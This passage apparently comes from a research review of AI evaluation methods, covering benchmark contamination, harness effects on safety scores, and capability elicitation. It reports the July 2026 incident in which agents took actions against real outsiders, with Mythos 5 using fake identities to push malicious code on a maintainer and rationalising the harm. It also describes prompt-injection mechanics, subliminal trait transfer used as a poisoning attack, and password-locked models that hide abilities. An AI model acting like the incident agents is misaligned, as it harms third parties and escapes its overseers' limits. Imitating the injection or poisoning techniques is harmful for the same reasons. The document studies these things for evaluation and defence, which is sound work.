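The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing 180 days before publication, which gave an overall median gap of 10.45 points. Assuming a full year reduces the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52 points, or less than three months of progress. These papers may not be typical, since medical papers give a date much more often than programming papers. But the result suggests that a good part of the 10.45 points could come from the assumed date.

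The audit mostly measures the age and price tier of the models, because each model has one fixed score on the index. A paper that tested the best available model with reasoning off, no tools and a tiny token budget would have a gap of zero. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model.

Papers often don't describe how the model was set up. Among 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts about models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to tools. Token budgets are often missing too, even from developers' own announcements. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, and 42 gave no token limit. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or to how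 it was tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how such choices might combine. They start from a score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark and calculate that nine downgrades, including a cheaper model, no reasoning and no tools, would lower it to 9.9%. They did not measure this combined effect. Six of the nine steps are estimates based on other comparisons, the other three also involve a change of model version, and the calculation multiplies effects that may overlap.

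### Where a larger budget doesn't help

A larger token budget in a test is informative only if someone could use that budget in practice. If a company's customer service agent stops after 200,000 tokens, a score obtained with 10 million overstates what the agent can do for customers. The higher-budget test is still useful for judging what a determined user could do with direct access to the model.

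*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents that used more tokens did not have higher success rates. This doesn't contradict AISI's results, because agents can use many tokens when they are stuck. To measure the effect of a token budget, researchers have to compare results on the same tasks under different limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) did this and found that much larger budgets barely helped one model on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, although the experiments went no higher than 5 million tokens.

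Models also stop making progress before their tokens run out. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and all attempts on HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. On Terminal-Bench 2, about a third of attempts used the whole token budget, so a higher limit was more likely to help there. A harness that prompted the model to try new approaches might have made better use of the unused tokens.

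AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and no patient to examine, and all six stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

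## When do tools and synthetic data inflate a test score?

A test can also overstate what a system can do. Sometimes the cause is contamination (test questions or answers reach the model in training or through a search during the test). In other cases the model has learned to do well on one kind of question and little else, or customers get a weaker configuration than the one tested.

### Finding the answers online

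Many programming benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed, so the solutions are on the public web. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and compared the harnesses offline.

Some of those attempts might have succeeded without the fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its older logs for tasks that models had solved by reading newer versions of the code. It found two such solutions among 498 tasks from the same benchmark, both by OpenAI's o3.

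Agents can also find copies of a whole benchmark. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and checked whether they retrieved copies from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved copies for about 3.4% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% across the benchmarks. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by only about half a point (0.034 × 15). But the check missed copies on other sites, so the full effect could be larger.

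Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that shows every step of its search, on six medical benchmarks. Contamination was worst on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where the agent opened pages that gave the answer for 24% of the questions. It got 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks accounted for about 2.4 points of its overall score of 87.3%. It scored 72.5% without search, so most of the 14.8-point gain from search probably had other causes.

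The paper's highest estimate, inflation of up to 4% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, looks too high. It matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search returned no suspicious web addresses (20.8%). But the detector found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, so those leaks can't have added more than 2 points.

Finding an answer online also raises a score less if the model already knows it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

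Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, after a better detection system flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Leaks inflate scores far more when a test asks a model to "predict" events that have already happened. Testers often restrict the search to pages from before the event, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that these date filters are unreliable. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

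The model's Brier score was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 without leaks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

### Test questions in new wording

Developers try to remove test questions from training data, often by searching for long runs of identical text. This method can miss questions that have been reworded. For example, "A shop sells pens at £2 each. How much do seven cost?" and "Find the price of 7 notebooks if one is £2" need the same calculation but share almost no text. Synthetic data makes the problem worse because rewriting existing text is one of the main ways to produce it.

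According to Arena's summary of *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a model with 13 billion weights scored 85.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on reworded versions of the exam's questions. Filters that look for identical text missed the rewordings. Filters that compare numerical summaries of meaning also missed them, because they couldn't tell a reworded question from other questions on the same subject. The researchers proposed having a language model compare the texts instead.

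This can also happen by accident. Yang and colleagues note that phi-1's developers found many synthetic examples similar to items in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A search for identical text had missed these examples.

The standard filters are still weak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data for the language model Olmo 3, looking for examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, whatever the wording. They found at least one example for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

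Some matches between training data and test problems aren't leaks in the usual sense. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for a function that flattens a list of lists, a common exercise that a model should arguably learn. The score is misleading when people read it as evidence of a more general ability.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Training on the reworded questions raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points, so holding back half of the benchmark wouldn't have revealed that the scores were inflated.

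The size of that gain may not be typical. The researchers based the number of rewordings on their estimate for MBPP, but they found no reworded MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the difference was also because the model without the rewordings got worse late in training.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they have to look in its behaviour for signs that it memorized the test. One method is to reword the test and see whether the score falls. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy fell by 19.8 points in law but only 2.1 in history. A large drop may mean that the model had memorized the original wording or that the new wording is less clear. And a model that trained on many rewordings might show no drop.

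Other methods check whether the model is unusually confident about the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models. When the models had undergone supervised fine-tuning on test questions, the best method rated a question from the training data more suspicious than an unseen one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

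A short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions made the detection methods less reliable while leaving much of the score inflation in place. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained in the same two stages on clean data only. When the researchers contaminated finished reasoning models as a last step, almost all the methods did little better than guessing, so a model that passes such a check may still be contaminated.

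### Students that copy a teacher's answers

A distilled model can sound like its teacher without having the teacher's knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and Snell (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied weaker models trained on the output of systems such as ChatGPT. These models copied ChatGPT's style well enough that human raters could miss their factual errors. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the training closed little or none of the gap between them and ChatGPT.

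This is now out of date as a general verdict on distillation. Student models trained on worked solutions from reasoning models have made large gains, as described earlier. The contamination experiments separate the gains due to learning from those due to leaked answers. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised a 7-billion-weight model's average by 11.3 points, and adding test questions with a stronger model's answers raised it by another 8.8. A tester who didn't know about the leak would have credited the whole gain of about 20 points to better reasoning.

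Gudibande and colleagues did allow that a better starting model or far more data could close the gap. Developers now have both.

The narrower finding, that student models improve mainly on what their training examples cover, has better support. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on Claude Opus 4.5's worked answers to half of the MuSR questions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 87% on the other half but stayed at about 28% on a separate set of detective puzzles. Guessing would have given about 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement. In programming, however, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a different test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

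A buyer comparing a cheap student with its teacher should therefore include tasks unlike the training examples, and check facts separately from style.

### Products that do less than the tested system

An accurate score can mislead a customer whose configuration differs from the one tested. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about half as high on the BenchCAD drawing test without tools as with them, so a customer whose software can't run the model's code should expect a result closer to the lower score. Scores on long tasks can also mislead customers who use the model in a product with a small token budget.

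A safety filter can also replace the model being tested. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a cybersecurity filter that sent blocked prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also caught harmless programming work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the company's software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, the drop would mean that roughly half the work went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's scores on other professional tasks barely changed.

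A debugging test showed a much larger fall, from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports, citing the news site Decrypt, that only 3 of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5 and that the test scored the other nine as zero. The test may have weighted some tasks more heavily, since nine zeros would limit a simple average to 25. Opus 4.8 would have answered those nine tasks for a user, so 25.9 measured neither Fable 5's ability nor the quality of the product.

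The way testers count blocked requests can affect a score more than the model does. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when evaluators counted refusals as failures. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators separated the results by which model answered. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. Reporting all three rates shows readers both what the model can do and what customers get.

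Filters also change between releases. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on web programming tasks, report that Fable 5.1 "does security work now". Its total was 58 of 63 runs, only one more than Fable 5's, so a customer who needs security work would learn little from the totals.

### What the defences cost

Running a test offline is the simplest way to stop a model from looking up answers, but some tasks need the web. Liu and Han had to drop 8 of 500 tasks and install in advance a part of OpenCode that it normally downloads on first use. An offline test also can't measure how well an agent searches the web. Giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents would help measure this, but someone has to build the collection and check it for answers.

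Blocking particular websites takes less work and leaves the rest of the web available, but it misses copies of the questions on other sites. Benchmark authors often include a marker text so that developers can find and exclude the questions. Han and colleagues found that other people had removed this marker from some copies.

Even an offline test can contain the answers. CAISI once left the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, and agents found it. Isolation can also fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment. Accounts differ on whether they got the answers this way. Because this is a single case and safeguards had been deliberately relaxed, it shows only that such a failure is possible.

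Private questions stay out of the training data, but the material they are based on may not. For example, if a hospital writes a secret test on genetic diseases from published case reports, a model may have trained on those reports and memorized the diagnoses. Angulo and colleagues point out that private questions can also follow a familiar pattern, ask about events covered in the model's training data, or become useless if the model finds the answers during the test. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

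New questions help when testing a model on events after its training ended, but *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) notes that new benchmarks are expensive and laborious to make and can also leak. It proposes reusing leaked benchmarks instead. One way to do that is to reword the old questions, though this won't help if the model has trained on similar rewordings.

Checking transcripts can catch what the other defences miss, and it lets testers leave web access on. CAISI warns that reading every transcript takes too long and that spot checks can miss rare cheating. It therefore has language models check transcripts against a list of known tricks for each benchmark, and people confirm the successful cases. The models can still miss some cases. In the search study, the automatic check caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified on one medical benchmark. Commercial research agents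 often show only a summary and a list of pages, so outsiders have little to review. An investigation after the July incident found that the transcripts had been altered.

Readers can rarely tell which of these defences a tester used. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers examine model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 21 documents about systems that could have found answers during a test, only one fully described how the testers had dealt with that risk. The count is approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about which systems carried this risk.

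## Do safety results for the bare model hold once tools or synthetic data are added?

A bare model's safety score is often close to its average score inside a harness, but it poorly predicts what one particular system will do. Tools also let a model act and read text written by strangers, which creates risks that a question-only test can't measure. Training on synthetic data can change a model's behaviour in ways that aren't visible in the data, and can weaken its refusals.

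### The same safety questions in four setups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models with and without a harness and analysed 60,112 answers. The models were versions available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

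One harness was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search tool that covered only the question's text. Another added a critic, a second copy of the model that looked for unsafe, biased or false content before the first copy gave its final answer. The last, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and combine the results.

In results pooled over all models and benchmarks, the ReAct loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

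The result for the ReAct loop is weak evidence about heavy tool use, because the models called a tool in only 24% of the recorded attempts and none of the tools reached the outside world. The critic's effect is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Gringras repeated the analysis under 384 combinations of reasonable choices, and 74.2% of them showed a statistically significant improvement from the critic.

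### How splitting a question changes the test

Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a problem into parts. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man who both applied for an office job, then ask which of them was bad with computers. The options are "the old man", "the young man" and "not enough information". A call that handles one part of the problem may never see the third option. The final call sees all the options, but it has to turn the earlier free-text answers into a choice.

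Gringras tested the effect of multiple-choice answer options in a separate experiment with five models. Removing the options raised the score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 on the sycophancy benchmark, and lowered it by 9.2 on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Part of each gap may come from the grading, because software read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free-text ones. Grading can matter a lot, since a cruder method that detected refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

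Removing the answer options raised scores on the bias and sycophancy questions, so their loss can't fully explain the drop under map-reduce. The drop may come from the last step, where the model has to fit answers to options that weren't used in the earlier calls. A different harness gave the complete question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. With it, the models gave 772 good multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as without it.

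### Why the average hides the large effects

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. The average change is a rise of only 1 point because the two nearly cancel out, but a company that runs Opus in this harness still gets the full 16.8-point drop.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But a harness can cause one extra unsafe answer in 14 and the share will still be this small, because each outcome is either safe or unsafe and most of the variation is between individual questions. If three quarters of answers are safe, the variance of one outcome is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The averages of the four setups differ from the bare model's by 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points, which gives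 a variance of about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of 0.1875. These averages also combine results from different models, so the opposite changes in Opus and Llama 4 cancel out.

Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately. The estimated reliability of a single combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support a decision about releasing a model. One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The map-reduce result still held when Gringras excluded Opus.

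### Do a model's answers predict an agent's acts?

Even with a harness, those benchmarks graded the models' written answers, not their actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that this kind of test can't support conclusions about agents. They criticize the common method of describing a situation to a model in a few sentences and asking what it would do or which action is right.

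They argue that a safety test should reveal a system's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave in real use, and not just whether it can recognise good behaviour. A questionnaire can do this only if its results correlate with behaviour. Psychologists hold personality questionnaires to the same standard, expecting people who score as extraverts to act like extraverts.

The next premise is that the model's answers must then carry over to its behaviour inside a harness, and its behaviour in some situations must carry over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first of these, which they consider a strong and poorly supported assumption.

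They then list four ways in which an agent's situation differs from that of a model answering a questionnaire. First, their inputs differ. In their example, a questionnaire states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and one cheerful email about a new model, and would have to notice for itself that anything was at stake. Second, the agent can run commands and send messages, while the questionnaire offers a few prepared answers. Third, the agent sees the results of its actions and responds to them. Fourth, its harness changes how it plans and reasons.

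Asking a model "what would you do?" in a questionnaire works only if the model can predict its own behaviour and is inclined to report it accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that questionnaire scores are not a valid measure of an agent's safety, but they call their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question whether the answers carry over to an agent's behaviour.

The best reply is that a test can predict behaviour without resembling it. Some questionnaires for people do this even though they leave out most of real life. The same weights produce a model's answers and its actions, so it would be surprising if the two were unrelated. There is also some evidence that results on different kinds of test are linked. Gringras cites *SafetyBench*, which found that models with better multiple-choice answers about safety also wrote safer text.

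But writing safe text is still answering, so this finding doesn't show that a model's actions will match its answers. The reply better supports using questionnaires to screen models, because a model that recommends harmful acts when asked is worrying, even if one that condemns them could still commit them. Settling the matter requires experiments that compare what a model says with what it does in the same situation, and an accident in 2026 led to some.

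### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most they could do, the institute left internet access on and turned the developers' cybersecurity filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

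In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Some runs had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution, which may have led the model to try other approaches, but it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

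Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet connection. They started just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

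This supports the argument about questionnaires in a way that a comparison of two different tests couldn't. The model had the same background when it answered and when it acted, so missing details in the question can't explain the gap. Of the six other models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar gap. But the result depends on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

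Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. It often justified its attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated, based on facts that didn't show this, such as signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. They think training that favours finishing tasks may be the cause, but they have no details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

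Anthropic's replays seem at first to conflict with this. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% with edits showing that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up.

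Timing could explain why the two sets of results differ. The institute started its replays when the model was about to submit the code, by which point evidence may have come too late. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic changed the model's reasoning, whereas the institute mostly added facts and left the model to draw the conclusion. Neither organisation has tested these explanations separately.

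To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its attempts at the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its attempts it wrote that its tool results were fake.

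A low figure can mean that a model was unable to proceed rather than unwilling. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, not harm. A better harness or an extra tool could remove those obstacles, and the same weights would then produce a worse safety result.

The newer Claude models attacked far less in both organisations' tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, but the institute can't rule out that the models held back because they suspected a safety test. Mythos 5 wrote about that possibility in only 2% of its attempts, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. All these experiments used hacking exercises, so they don't show how often models' actions differ from their answers in office work or customer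 service.

### Prompt injection

Some risks are absent from a bare model because they depend on what the model reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email, code file or other text that a model will read while working for someone else. According to UK AISI, an agent tried this itself during the July incident by leaving instructions for other people's AI systems to find.

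Prompt injection is possible because the model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens. A harness can label a web page as a tool result, and developers train models to treat such text as information, not instructions. But the model has to apply that distinction each time, because the network's design doesn't enforce it.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one email tells the assistant to forward the latest invoices to a stranger. A bare model given only the user's request never sees that instruction. If the user pastes the email into a chat, the model sees it but can at worst write a misleading summary. An agent with access to the mailbox can send the invoices. The attack therefore requires text from someone other than the user, and the damage it can do depends on which tools the model has.

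Ordinary refusal tests don't cover injected instructions, because they check how a model responds to a harmful request from its user. In an injection attack, the user is honest and the request is harmless. A low failure rate can also mislead when an agent reads a lot. If the agent obeys 1% of injected instructions and encounters 50 of them, the chance that at least one works is about 39%, by the same calculation as for the 50-step task earlier. Attackers can raise that chance by rewording their text until it works. Limiting what the agent may do without approval reduces the harm when an attack succeeds.

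### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking synthetic data for harmful text before training on it may not be enough. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait.

In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked in various ways to name its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

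Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Another teacher had been trained to write insecure code, and such training can also make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model. The trait also passed through worked solutions to school maths problems, even when the researchers kept only correct ones. This setup is closer to how developers distil models.

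The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models. This suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden meaning, such as a code for owls, because any capable model should have been able to learn it. The trait also did not appear when the researchers put the numbers into a model's context window instead of training the model on them.

A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εu, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, u is the direction in which the teacher's own training moved it, and ε is small. Let J be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs on the training prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJu. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

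v = ηε · JᵀJu

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

v · u = ηε · ‖Ju‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves at least partly towards the teacher unless, to this level of approximation, the teacher's outputs on those prompts are unchanged. For example, if a model has two weights, J = (1, 2) and u = (1, 0), the student's change is proportional to (1, 2). The student's first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, and its second weight also changes, although the teacher's didn't. If the student starts from different weights, matching the same outputs requires different changes, and the result no longer applies.

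The proof covers a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, while real students train for many steps on only the words the teacher produced. It therefore shows that transfer is possible but doesn't predict how strong it will be. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained a student only on images of random noise, using extra outputs unrelated to digits, and it recognised more than half of the digits in a test.

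Later work has made subliminal learning look weaker in some cases and more general in others. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

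Draganov, Dur and colleagues then reported in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that a version modified for use as an attack did work between different models. It still worked after another model paraphrased the whole dataset. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) found that selecting certain examples from an ordinary dataset could give models of different designs a hidden preference or a different persona.

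Using a different starting model therefore gives some protection against accidents, but not against someone who deliberately chooses the data. Accidents are most likely inside a single company, where developers often use one version of a model to write training data for the next. If the older version has an unnoticed fault, checking each example may not keep that fault out of the new one.

### Do refusals survive distillation?

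Developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse certain requests and partly by adding filters around them. Distillation doesn't copy the filters, because they are separate programs. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so even an exact copy of the weights wouldn't determine which safeguards apply. A filter on the teacher's service can keep some dangerous answers out of the student's training data, but whoever runs the student has to supply a new filter for its users.

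A student model can learn to refuse requests from its teacher's text if that text contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style but not its knowledge, and that they also picked up some of its caution and wrote less toxic text. A collection of maths solutions contains no refusals, so a student that starts without safety training will not gain it from them.

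A model that already refuses harmful requests can become less likely to refuse them after training on another model's outputs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a safety-trained Llama model also did worse on safety tests after distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

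Adding refusals to the training data can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes three small models trained on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages. On a separate test, all three became more likely to comply with harmful requests, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the data reduced this effect and in some cases reversed it.

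Mixing safety examples into general training data worked better. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the total, made models substantially safer without making them noticeably less capable. With too many, the models started to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

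## How can a model be tested when tools and training may be added later?

A developer can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but it can measure how much the best current tools and training raise the model's score, leave a margin for later ones, and test again when something important changes. How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose of the test.

### Two questions that need different tests

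Testing should show both how a product will behave for its users and what the model could do at its best in anyone's hands. For the first, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running the model in the harness that customers will get. For the second, they recommend running it in several harnesses and taking the best result.

The rest of the configuration differs too. Suppose a broadband company uses a model to answer customers' questions. A test of that product keeps the filters on, uses the company's own tools and token limit, and counts refusing a harmful request as a good result. To test whether the same model could help someone break into a network, testers switch off the filters, add hacking tools and allow millions of tokens. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so they may need a version that hardly ever refuses.

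Neither result can replace the other. A model that refuses every request in the hacking test scores zero, and an attacker who trains the refusals away gets abilities that the test didn't measure. But a high hacking score with the filters off doesn't show how often the broadband assistant would help an attacker.

### Ways to look for the maximum

Trying several harnesses and keeping the best score tends to give a result that is too high. If five harnesses all have a true score of 50, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 5 points, the best of the five will average about 56. Testers can avoid this by using half of the tasks to choose the harness and reporting its score on the other half.

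In its November 2025 report, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As an extreme case, METR also calculated that an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any agent on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that did this well with only one attempt per task.

Testers can also fine-tune the model before the test to remove refusals or to show it what a good answer looks like. With enough examples, this teaches the model new abilities and reveals existing ones. The score then overstates what the original model can do, but it is still relevant if attackers could do the same training, as they can with an open-weight model.

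A curve of scores at different token budgets is more informative than a single score. METR plotted the time horizon against the number of tokens used, counting unfinished attempts as failures. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. A flattened curve suggests that more tokens wouldn't help much in the same harness. If the curve is still rising at the end, as in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, the last score is only a lower limit on what the model can do with more tokens.

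### Checking the methods against a known answer

Nobody normally knows the most a model can do, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested elicitation methods on models with a known, hidden ability. The researchers trained a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt began and ended with a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one.

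The score with the password shows what the model can really do, so it is possible to calculate how much of the hidden ability another method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model scores 20 when locked, 60 with the password and 55 after fine-tuning without the password, the fine-tuning has recovered 35 of the 40 points lost to locking, or 88%.

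In the experiments, a few high-quality examples were often enough to recover the full ability. Fine-tuning on one kind of task could also unlock others, even ones locked with a different password. When the researchers could score answers but had no good examples, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. Its lower reliability is a serious limitation for tests of future models, because there may be nobody who can write good examples of tasks beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer that the model never gives, as Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation showed.

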